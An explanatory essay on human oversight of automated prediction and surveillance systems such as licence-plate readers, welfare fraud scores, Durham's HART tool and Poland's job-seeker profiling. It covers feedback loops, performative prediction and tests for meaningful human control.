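# Human control of automated prediction and surveillance systems, and the ability to switch them off

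## What prediction and surveillance systems do and where people take part in them

Police forces, welfare offices, courts and border agencies use prediction and surveillance software to help them decide whom to stop, inspect, refuse or investigate. A prediction system gives a person, place or case a score or category meant to forecast behaviour, for example how likely a benefit claim is to be fraudulent or a defendant is to reoffend. A surveillance system records people or vehicles with cameras or other sensors, compares the recordings with a database and raises an alert when something matches. Licence-plate readers and live facial recognition work this way. The deploying body is the public body or company that uses such a system on people, and the supplier is the company that builds, hosts or owns it. Some deploying bodies build their own systems.

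Prediction here means estimating something unknown from existing records. The unknown can be a past event as well as a future one, such as whether a household has already received too much in welfare payments. Monitoring means recording everyone who passes a place, or everyone on a register, so that officials can pick out particular cases. Control is the power to change what a system does or what happens to people because of it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, includes this power in its definition of human oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) requires a person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, so someone who may only watch does not meet the definition.

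### The chain from data to action

Prediction, monitoring and control form a chain of six steps. The chain often forms a loop, because the record of one action can serve as data for the next decision.

| Link | What happens | Who shapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sensors record passers-by, or an office gathers files | Legislators who permit the collection; people whose past conduct and decisions fill the records |
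| Score or match | Software computes a risk score or compares a record with a list | Designers, at the supplier or in-house; whoever compiles the list |
| Alert | A case that scores high or matches the list reaches an official | Designers and managers who set the threshold |
| Human review | A reviewer accepts or rejects the output | The reviewer, within the time and rules that managers allow |
| Action | A roadside stop, a home visit, a refused payment | The official who acts; the person affected, who may object or appeal |
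| New record | The outcome enters the files | The official who writes it down; managers who count the totals |

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a similar loop for AI systems that act on their own, and strictly separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. This separation is also useful for older and simpler software. Different people usually take part at these stages, and each sees only part of what the others did.

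### A camera flags a stolen car

Virginia's legislature passed a detailed statute on plate readers in 2025, so the state is a useful example for following one alert from start to finish. When an owner reports a car stolen, police enter its plate in the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the FBI's index of stolen property and wanted people, and the plate joins a "hot list" of vehicles that police want to find. Under the Virginia State Police's *Automatic License Plate Recognition System Model Policy* (2025), the State Police send out the NCIC list four times a day. Local agencies can add their own lists, and individual users can enter a plate by hand if they give a legal reason, a description of the vehicle and a contact number that someone answers around the clock.

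Cameras on poles, bridges and patrol cars photograph every plate that passes. The Brennan Center's *Automatic License Plate Readers* explains that they also log the time, the date and the vehicle's coordinates. Software converts each image into characters and checks whether they match a plate on the hot list, which involves no forecasting. If they match, an officer gets an alert. According to the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, an officer in a patrol car can compare the software's reading with the photograph and use a wider image to identify which vehicle carries the plate.

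The officer is the reviewer, who must accept or reject each of the system's outputs. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, an alert does not by itself amount to reasonable suspicion, the legal ground an American officer needs to stop a car. Before making the stop, the officer must either develop independent suspicion or confirm that the plate or the vehicle's features match the entry in the database. Prosecutors cannot use evidence that police obtained by breaking this rule.

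An officer may receive a false alert because the software misread a plate or because the list still includes a car that its owner has recovered. *Automated License Plate Readers*, a policy of the Providence Police Department in Rhode Island, warns officers about both errors and allows them only to follow a car when they have nothing but an alert. Officers can catch a misreading by comparing the photograph with the list entry, but this won't reveal an outdated entry because the plate really is on the list. A radio call to someone with more recent information can catch that error. The Virginia State Police encourage officers to verify alerts by radio but do not require it.

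A stop creates new records. The system keeps the original read for 21 days and the log of searches for two years, or longer if a case is pending. Under the model policy, managers should audit at least 5% of alert-based stops each month. Every agency must also report each year how many vehicles it stopped on alerts, along with the race, ethnicity, age and gender of the drivers. The State Police combine the figures and send them to the governor and the legislature, which wrote the list of permitted uses. Earlier in the process, the supplier must certify that its system can delete the data on time and that the supplier will not sell the data. The contract must make the data the agency's property. Drivers become involved when they are stopped, and may know nothing about any of these steps.

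### A welfare office scores its recipients

France's family-benefit offices, the Caf, pay 13.8 million households a month and use a risk score to choose some of the files they check. The score estimates the risk that a household has received money it was not owed, whether through error or fraud. Their national fund, CNAF, reports in *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) that only 7% of the checks prompted by the score in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud. CNAF attributes many of the errors to complex legislation, so legislators influence the process before anyone writes software.

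The score in use since January 2026 is based on earlier decisions by recipients and inspectors. Each year the offices check 6,000 randomly drawn files. CNAF took 12,000 of them, covering October 2021 to March 2023, and looked for features associated with overpayments of at least €600 that lasted at least six months. About 18% of the files had such an overpayment. The designers chose the €600 threshold, which affects who comes under scrutiny. CNAF notes that the same threshold now covers more households than it did in the 2018 model because benefits have risen with inflation. Random selection also matters, because a sample of files that officials already suspected would have built those suspicions into the score.

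The model is a logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted features of a file and converts the total into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of a large and lasting overpayment, each x is a feature of the file and each b is its weight. Each feature multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by a fixed factor. In the version for the months before France introduced pre-filled income declarations, receiving more than €250 a month of *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low earners, multiplies the odds by 2.7. Having a partner without work multiplies them by 1.3. A household with both features therefore has about 3.5 times the odds of a single person with no top-up whose file is otherwise the same. CNAF left out nationality, gender and address, and freezes the formula for several years so that the results of checks do not feed back into it.

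Software scores every household monthly, and inspectors work from a list ranked from highest to lowest risk. The number of checks the offices can carry out determines how far down the list they go. Inspectors can depart from the list, and they also consider other information and the route of a day's home visits. CNAF's press document, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), therefore describes the decision to check as a human one. The extent of human judgment in that decision has not yet been measured, but CNAF plans to track which files stay unchecked after several months, broken down by score.

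In 2024, the previous version of the score led to 166,000 checks. These were less than 1% of all checks, most of which are automatic data comparisons, but 46% of in-person checks. After a check, a household may have to repay money or may learn that the office owes it some. In October 2024, a coalition that includes recipients' groups and unions challenged the score itself before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The coalition argues in the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) that the score puts millions of people under surveillance and singles out the poorest. CNAF replies that income has to count where benefits depend on it, and that its current model targets households with low and changeable earnings more than those with no income.

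### Three positions for a person

Officials take part in these systems at different points. Often a person approves each output before anything happens, which lawyers and engineers call having a "human in the loop". The Virginia officer does this, and so do caseworkers at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), who handle requests for early payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. A model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and requests above a threshold go to staff, as Counsel's *Good decision making* explains. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the caseworker sees no score and does not know that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in a randomly chosen control group of requests and compares caseworkers' decisions on the two groups. This design should limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's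 output without enough independent checking. The department approves some other requests automatically, and no person looks at those before the money goes out.

A person can also let the system act and step in when something looks wrong. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that assesses applications and refers them to an official when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. Intervening can still prevent harm if it happens before the output takes effect, but this depends on the system detecting hard cases and the person paying attention. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver who was supposed to take over was watching a television show.

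Managers and legislators set a system's aims and review its overall results, but do not decide individual cases. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is one such review, a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025. It found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, yet caseworkers refused the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. The model also referred some age groups more often even though caseworkers refused a smaller share of their referred requests. The department decided to retrain the model and keep it running in the meantime. One weakness of the assessment is that it counts a referral as correct whenever the caseworker refuses payment, even if the refusal was a mistake.

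### Override, suspension and shutdown

People in different positions have different powers to reject an output or stop the system. In an override, a reviewer rejects or changes one output. A suspension temporarily halts the whole system, and a shutdown ends its operation with no plan to resume.

Rotterdam's welfare office suspended a fraud-scoring model and later shut it down. The city began using the model, built by the consulting firm Accenture, in 2017, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. The model scored about 30,000 recipients, and each year the city investigated, on average, the 1,000 it ranked as riskiest (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). An official who left one high-scoring recipient alone would have overridden a single output. In 2021 the city suspended the whole model, though it could still have restarted it. Outside auditors had found that residents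 could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports. The city discontinued the model in 2023, according to *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes.

The Virginia officer can only override the system's alerts. If the officer rejects one, the cameras keep photographing traffic and the plate stays on the hot list, so the next camera along the road can send the same alert to a colleague. The agency decides whether to halt the system. Under the model policy, its programme manager should have decision-making authority and manages the user accounts. The Code of Virginia allows but does not require agencies to use plate readers, so an agency can also give them up. A state purchasing division decides which systems agencies may use, and the legislature could withdraw its permission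 from every agency at once. A legal right to demand a stop does not guarantee the practical ability to turn the cameras off and keep them off, and this difference is central to some American cities' disputes with their camera suppliers.

An officer's signature on an alert therefore does not show what the officer's judgement added to the match, or whether anyone checks that judgement. It also does not settle who is accountable for a wrongful stop, meaning who must explain it to a body that can question them, judge their conduct and impose consequences. That could be the officer, the agency, the supplier or whoever left a recovered car on the list. If the alerts keep going wrong, someone other than the officer has to be able to switch the system off.

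## How people and machines jointly produce a decision

Agency is the capacity to act. Scholars disagree about what this capacity requires, so a licence-plate reader or a fraud score has agency under some definitions but not others.

The broadest definition of an agent is anything that makes a difference to what happens. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) takes this idea from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who applied it to people. According to *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle), Bruno Latour, a founder of actor-network theory, extended it to objects such as hammers and door closers. Scoring and matching systems easily fit this definition. If the Virginia camera had misread the stolen car's plate, the officer would have had no alert and probably no reason to stop the car.

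Many philosophers also require an agent to act on reasons or intentions. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* divides agency into eight dimensions, including goal-directedness (reliably bringing about a particular result) and reflexivity (reflecting on one's own goals and reasons). Crook gives a video recommender trained to maximise viewing time a rough rating of high for goal-directedness and very low for reflexivity. The French family-benefit score is much simpler. Its designers chose the target and calculated the weights, and the formula cannot reconsider whether €600 is a sensible threshold.

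A third view ties agency to being answerable. Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give one another in particular situations, and that it cannot be measured as a quantity inside an individual. People can also give this status to software, and some users treat chatbots as agents. But a household that loses a benefit because of a regression formula cannot question the formula or make it bear consequences, so it has to turn to the people who chose the formula and acted on it.

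### Agency spread over people and devices

Latour, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and the sociologist Werner Rammert all argue that agency arises from the way people and devices work together. They reject the idea that only the person acts and the device is just a tool. Kropp and Renner call this "co-agency" and illustrate it with a boy who washes his hands compulsively. A wristband measures his heart rate and skin conductance. When his stress rises, it vibrates gently and he tries a technique he learned in therapy. What he does next depends on his own effort, his therapists' advice and the threshold in the software.

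Latour also distinguished intermediaries, which pass something on unchanged, from mediators, which transform it. Kropp and Renner argue that algorithms are nearly always mediators because they select and weigh information. The French score fits this description because it turns a household's file into a position on a list. An inspector who starts at the top of that list sees the households in an order that the designers' choices produced.

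Critics object that this view can hide who holds power. The sociologist Monica Casper warned in 1994 that attributing agency to non-humans might draw attention away from human accountability. Suchman shares some of this concern. She and Jutta Weber, writing about autonomous weapons, kept the idea of shared agency but called for a clear account of how humans and machines differ. Timaite and Castelle add that companies have a motive to describe their products as agents, because doing so lets them shift blame onto the products.

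The objection is strong, but it does not refute the description of joint action. Many people and devices can contribute to a result while only a few people have the power to change the arrangement. Kropp and Renner themselves accept that particular people, and never the system itself, authorise the introduction of an AI system. In the French case, managers can replace the score, inspectors can depart from its ranking, and households can do neither. The causal description alone cannot establish who should answer for the result.

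### Human work inside the software

Even the machine's contribution to a decision includes human work. In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) describes most current AI as "Human-Aided AI", a network of computers and people whose output looks like the work of computers alone. He argues that companies build their business on capturing what users do and design interfaces to make users supply training data. They also pay workers in poorer countries or insecure jobs low rates for small tasks.

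One of Mühlhoff's examples is an online game from 2003 in which players typed words to describe pictures. In four months, almost 14,000 unpaid players produced nearly 1.3 million labels for about 290,000 images, and Google later used the game to improve its image search. Facebook users who tagged friends in photographs also supplied examples for the company's face-recognition system. Mühlhoff stresses that such systems still need people after launch, because new faces and topics keep appearing.

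Public bodies rely more on their own officials and on the people they investigate. The French family-benefit score, for example, is based on inspectors' findings. The part of Mühlhoff's account that requires constant feedback fits this system less well, because the French fund keeps its formula unchanged for several years. A plate reader also doesn't need feedback from an officer's stop to match characters to a list.

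Mühlhoff adds to the debate about power by drawing on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Wiener thought a governing machine would be dangerous mainly because a small group could use it to increase their control over everyone else. A system can therefore depend on the work of thousands of people, most of whom have no say in how it operates.

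### Does the machine advise and the human decide?

Organizations that deploy these systems often say that the software only advises and a human decides. The French fund says this about its checks, and Durham Constabulary in northern England said it about its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). The claim is true only if the official has real options, has some information besides the software's output, and can act against that output.

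HART sorted people in police custody into high, moderate or low risk of reoffending within two years. Cambridge statisticians built it with the force from data on about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012 (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*). It used 34 predictors, most of them about the person's criminal history. One purpose was to identify people for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let those who completed it avoid prosecution.

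The rules for Checkpoint suggest that HART restricted custody officers' options, although Oswald and colleagues, who include a member of the Durham force, write that it would not. People in the moderate category were eligible, but those in the high category were not, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*. Fair Trials, a campaign group that wants to ban such tools, found that the force had assessed 12,200 people 22,265 times. About 3,300 of the assessments were high-risk, though the group's figures for the three categories add up to 400 more than its total. Durham has not released figures on how many people entered Checkpoint or faced prosecution after an assessment, so it is unclear how strictly officers applied the rule.

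The claim that officers had independent information is better supported. HART used only data held in the force's own systems, including postcode profiles that, according to Fair Trials, Durham had bought from Experian. Officers also had local knowledge and access to other data systems. The force required them to make their own forecast whenever they used the tool. They were clearly not just copying the output, because in early results they agreed with HART only 55.5% of the time. Some of this agreement was probably chance, since both put most people in the moderate category.

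Officers' forecasts were also nearly as accurate as HART's. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that, in a follow-up of people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017, HART was right 53.8% of the time and officers 52.2%. The tool added little to officers' accuracy, which is a better criticism than Fair Trials' comparison to flipping a coin, because a random choice among three categories would be right only a third of the time.

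HART's designers treated some mistakes as worse than others, a difference that overall accuracy does not reflect. Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge criminologist who oversaw the study, explains in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* that the real power of machine learning is in choosing which errors to avoid. Wrongly calling a dangerous person low-risk can put victims in danger, while wrongly calling someone high-risk can keep that person out of Checkpoint. The designers had to weigh these harms before an officer saw any forecast, so they made part of each decision in advance.

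Officers could disagree with HART's forecast, but their disagreement affected the decision only if they could act on it. If the Checkpoint rule was binding, an officer could not offer a place to someone HART had rated high-risk, even if the officer thought the person deserved one. The officer could still make an independent forecast, but HART's category would automatically exclude the person from Checkpoint.

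Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls an arrangement "quasi-automation" when a person merely rubber-stamps decisions that are otherwise fully automated. One of his examples is border police who search passengers selected by software that analyses airline bookings and social media data. Officers can in theory ignore a recommendation, but Wagner argues that in practice they search everyone the software selects, partly because each search, even one that finds nothing, helps the police test whether the software is targeting the right people. The officer is still personally liable for the search, while the software's developers are not.

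Wagner's evidence for this case is thin. He relies on conversations with people who know the field and on an estimate from Frontex, the EU border agency, that a guard has 12 seconds on average to judge a traveller. The estimate covers ordinary border checks, and he infers that guards would hardly have more time for an algorithm's results. His example shows how a formal choice can become meaningless in practice, but not how often this happens.

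His criteria are more widely useful. Quasi-automation is more likely when reviewers have little time, poor training or little support, when they must adapt to the system, and when they lack relevant information. It is also more likely when they carry heavy liability or lack the authority to change the result. By these criteria, HART's officers were well informed but may have lacked authority over who could join Checkpoint. The caseworkers at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, who see no score, have a real choice and some protection from automation bias.

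Wagner adds that a reviewer with real agency should change decisions regularly. However, a reviewer may rarely override a system because the system is rarely wrong. A low override rate is therefore a reason to examine the reviewers' errors, but does not by itself prove that they are rubber-stamping.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

People also shape a system's later predictions by acting on its earlier ones. In a 2017 study of HART, quoted by Fair Trials, the researchers warned that the model's postcode data could have this effect. If police concentrated on postcodes with high forecasts, they would arrest more people there, and those arrests would train later versions of the model. The developers still wanted to refresh HART with recent data, because an old model cannot adapt when police priorities change.

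*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this kind of loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn holds red balls for crimes that police have recorded in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. A district with 60% of the recorded crime therefore gets 60% of the patrols on average. Nobody records crime in the other district that day.

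Suppose both districts have the same true crime rate, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The officer goes to A with probability 0.6. Since a patrol is equally likely to find crime in either district, the next ball added is also red with probability 0.6. The expected share of red balls is then (60 + 0.6) / 101, which is still 0.6. On average, the split does not move towards 50/50, however many crimes the officer records.

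Chance can still move the split in either direction. Ensign and colleagues use a known result to show that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, with the starting numbers of balls as its parameters. If A starts with 60 balls and B with 40, A's long-run share averages 60%, and B catches up with or overtakes A in only about 2% of runs. If the officer chose a district each day by tossing a fair coin, the records would eventually show that the two rates were equal.

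Now suppose that a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If s is the share of patrols sent to B, the share of new records that come from B is:

0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

This is larger than s unless one district already has every patrol. B's share therefore tends to grow even if B starts behind, as the table shows. The last column gives the share after a correction that Ensign and colleagues propose.

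| Patrols sent to B | New records from B, equal rates | New records from B, 11% against 10% | The same unequal rates, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 42.3% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 90.8% | 52.4% |

Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually approaches 100%, although B has only 52.4% of the crime, but this can take a very long time. With rates this close, B's count grows roughly as A's count to the power of 1.1. If both districts start with the same large number of records, A's count has to grow a thousandfold before B gets two-thirds of the patrols.

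The loop works much faster if police discard old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing per round. The area with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving nearly all of them.

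Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight in the 10% and 11% example, Ensign and colleagues' equation gives B a long-run share of 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. This result depends on residents reporting crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues also simulated a year of patrols guided by PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting program, which remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

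### Correcting the records

The proposed correction is to discard more records from the district with more patrols. If police go to district A 90% of the time and district B 10% of the time, they discard each crime record from A with probability 90% and each one from B with probability 10%. The chance of adding a record is then 0.9 × 0.1 × the crime rate for A, and 0.1 × 0.9 × the crime rate for B. The multiplier is 0.09 in both districts, so new records arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to groups they sampled more heavily.

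Police could apply this filter to the data without changing the forecasting software. In the simulations with the filter, PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio. Residents' reports don't need the filter because they don't come from patrols.

The correction depends on strong assumptions. It requires patrols to discover crime at the true rate, so it would fail if officers searched more aggressively in one district. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports vary by area and type of crime, and that their solution might not work under those conditions. Police must also know how they allocated their patrols and keep sending some to every district. The model covers two districts and one count of crimes, and assumes that patrols never deter anyone.

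*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) uses a richer simulation, set in Baltimore, to compare several allocation systems and track patrols in Black and White neighbourhoods. Police were spread more evenly on the first simulated day than about a year later, which fits the feedback account. The study measures accuracy as the proportion of all crimes that police detect. This can be measured only in a simulation, because a real police force does not know how many crimes it has missed.

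### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change the records but leave crime itself unchanged. Predictions can also alter the behaviour they are supposed to forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. If a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, for example, the extra cost makes default more likely. The authors measure a model's error with what they call performative risk:

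PR(θ) = E_{Z ∼ D(θ)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

Here θ stands for the model's settings, such as the weights in a score. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when people use a model with those settings. Z is one case from that distribution, and ℓ is the size of the model's error on it. Performative risk is the model's average error in the conditions that its own use creates. Ordinary machine learning assumes the distribution is the same whichever model people use.

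An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added here, shows how a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose that 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast a 50% risk, and that each percentage point the forecast rises above 50 adds 0.2 points to the actual rate. The bank observes 70% and raises its forecast to match, but this makes loans more expensive and pushes defaults to 74%. It retrains the model to forecast 74%, and defaults rise to 74.8%. The process settles at 75%, where the forecast and the outcome agree.

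Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. Anyone who checked the forecast against the records would find it perfectly accurate, even though it had helped cause some of the defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) argues more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make forecasts that no feasible test can distinguish from the real results.

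If error means the squared difference between forecast and outcome, a forecast of 83.3% has the lowest performative risk in this example, lower than the stable model's. It exaggerates the danger, but it drives actual defaults up to 76.7%, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are more one-sided. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes learning about people and steering them as two ways to reduce error. A lender that cared only about this measure would have a reason to steer its customers towards default.

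Repeated retraining does not always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the error measure has a suitable mathematical shape and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of algorithms that update continuously. But a stable model may still be unfair or wrong. In the urn model with equal crime rates, every split of patrols is stable because it produces crime records in the same proportion, such as 60/40.

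Low error can also be the wrong goal. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes accuracy from the wish to influence events, as when doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it. A burglary forecast that brings patrols and deters burglars will look wrong in the records even though it helped prevent burglaries. Another weakness is the assumption that the same model always produces the same distribution of cases, which fails if a police force changes its tactics or loses half its patrols. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real starting data, but they modelled people's responses instead of observing them.

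HART may have affected the outcomes it forecast. If Checkpoint reduced reoffending, excluding high-risk people would have left them more likely to reoffend and made the forecast look more accurate. Comparing forecasts with later arrests cannot separate this effect from good prediction. Durham could have tested for it by offering Checkpoint to a random selection of high-risk people and comparing their reoffending with that of the others. France's family-benefit offices face a simpler problem because their score estimates whether an overpayment has already happened, which a check cannot change.

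## When a person's involvement counts as control

Durham's custody officers could disagree with HART's forecast, but if the Checkpoint rule was binding, their disagreement did not affect what happened to the detainee. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed tests to distinguish such involvement from control, and legislators and courts have written others into law. The tests can lead to different conclusions about the same case, mainly because some apply only to the reviewer and others to the whole arrangement of people, rules and software.

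### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of having a reviewer, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough about the risks, the possible interventions and what each would do.
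- Self-control: the reviewer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that attention inevitably wanders lacks this.
- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests.

All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. A reviewer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, but may still be a bad reviewer. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately marks down applicants of colour. The oversight fails even though this person has complete control in the everyday sense and is fully to blame.

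They also separate "pseudo-options" from options that are real but unattractive. A stop button that isn't connected to anything is a pseudo-option, while one that halts an entire production line is a real option, even if nobody wants to press it. If the Checkpoint rule was binding, a Durham officer's disagreement was a pseudo-option because it couldn't change who got a place on the programme. People seem to notice the difference. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash.

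### Poland's profiles for job seekers

Poland's employment offices offer a good test because staff could override the profiling software and the government counted how often they did. From 2014 to 2019, every office had to sort job seekers into three "assistance profiles". According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the software added up points for the answers to 24 questions, each worth between 0 and 8 points. A higher total supposedly meant that the person was harder to employ. A total above 22 put someone in the second profile, and one above 59 put them in the third. Eight answers, including age, sex and length of unemployment, came from the office's records, and a counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview.

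Civil servants wrote most of the questionnaire, and they gave points for attitudes as well as circumstances. Job seekers received 4 points if they had registered mainly to get health insurance, and 7 if they thought the office should find them work. Being a woman added 1 point. A man and a woman with otherwise identical answers could therefore score 59 and 60, which would put him in the second profile and her in the third.

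That one point affected what help a person could get. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. Around 30% of job seekers were in the third profile, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. They could use only outsourced services and optional programmes, which few offices provided, and they had no right to appeal against their profile.

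The ministry had first intended the profile as advice, with staff making the final decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. Both figures can be true because there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is about 1.4 changes per counsellor.

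Counsellors had several reasons to leave a profile unchanged. They could accept the computer's result without explanation, but changing it meant typing a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

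| Condition | In the Polish offices |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Real. A changed profile changed which programmes a person could apply for, though there was too little money for everyone eligible. |
| Epistemic access | Weak. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in, often in a shared room. |
| Self-control | Doubtful. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day when the scheme began. |
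| Fitting intentions | Mixed. Offices earned bonuses for placing people in work, which gave staff a reason to favour the most employable. |

The override was therefore available but unattractive. Sterz and colleagues make the general point that reviewers who must file a report after an override may accept outputs they would otherwise reject. In its handbook, the ministry also told counsellors that they could change a profile when a job seeker's attitude did not match the answers given. This advice was meant to catch people trying to outsmart the questionnaire, and it did little to encourage counsellors to look for mistakes in the score.

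Counsellors rarely overrode the system, but they still influenced its results. They decided how to phrase each question and which of the fixed answers came closest to what the person had said. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor recorded a homeless person's problem as "too much competition" if the difficulty was the lack of an address, and as poor self-presentation if it was hygiene. Another way of dealing with homelessness was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, call these practices working around the system without openly correcting it.

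The counsellors often shaped the result, but the official record attributed it to the computer. Job seekers could not see which answer the counsellor had ticked, so they could not correct it. A reviewer's hidden influence may help one person and harm another, and nobody can check which.

### Control through the whole system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed a test that covers more than a reviewer's circumstances. They developed it for weapons that select their own targets, but intended it for civilian systems too. It builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own decision process and that process can respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process,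 which gives them two conditions for meaningful human control.

They call the first condition tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and with the facts those reasons depend on. They illustrate a failure with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted the pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Tracking therefore depends on what the system would do if the facts were different, so a good record on past cases is not enough to establish it.

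The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. A person can be responsible because of an earlier choice, as when a drunk driver is too impaired to avoid a crash but is to blame for having chosen to drink. No one meets the condition if programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

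Under this test, having a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, and it is not always necessary. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control. A system that nobody supervises case by case can still pass if it reliably follows the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and someone understands it and answers for it. Passing the test doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is culpable because of that control.

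The Polish profile fails the tracking condition on the available evidence. Becoming homeless would change a job seeker's score only if a counsellor improvised an answer. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (*Are the algorithms misleading?*, 2021) found that the profile's designers had misconceived the basic variable and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis.

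The score did not track even the ministry's own reasons. The questionnaire was plainly designed to penalise people who wanted health insurance more than a job. But the penalty points pushed them towards the third profile, whose members kept their free health insurance and did not have to look for work. The score therefore gave people who only wanted insurance what they had come for.

It is harder to judge whether the system met the tracing condition. The formula was a simple sum that the officials who wrote it could understand. However, the ministry promoted the tool as an objective measurement and left the final decision to counsellors, many of whom treated the computer's result as final. This resembles the case of the programmers and the commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that users must check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers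 must not make this unduly difficult. The ministry refused to disclose the scoring rules to the public until it lost a court case in 2016.

The Polish arrangement falls short on both the reviewer test and the whole-system test, but each test calls for different repairs. Smaller caseloads and an easier override would have made the counsellors better reviewers by Sterz and colleagues' standard, but the score would still have counted a point against every woman and ignored homelessness. A well-founded score, with criteria set by statute and a named official answerable for it, might have met the conditions of meaningful human control with no counsellor involved, though the people it misjudged would then have needed another way to seek help.

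### Decisions based solely on automated processing

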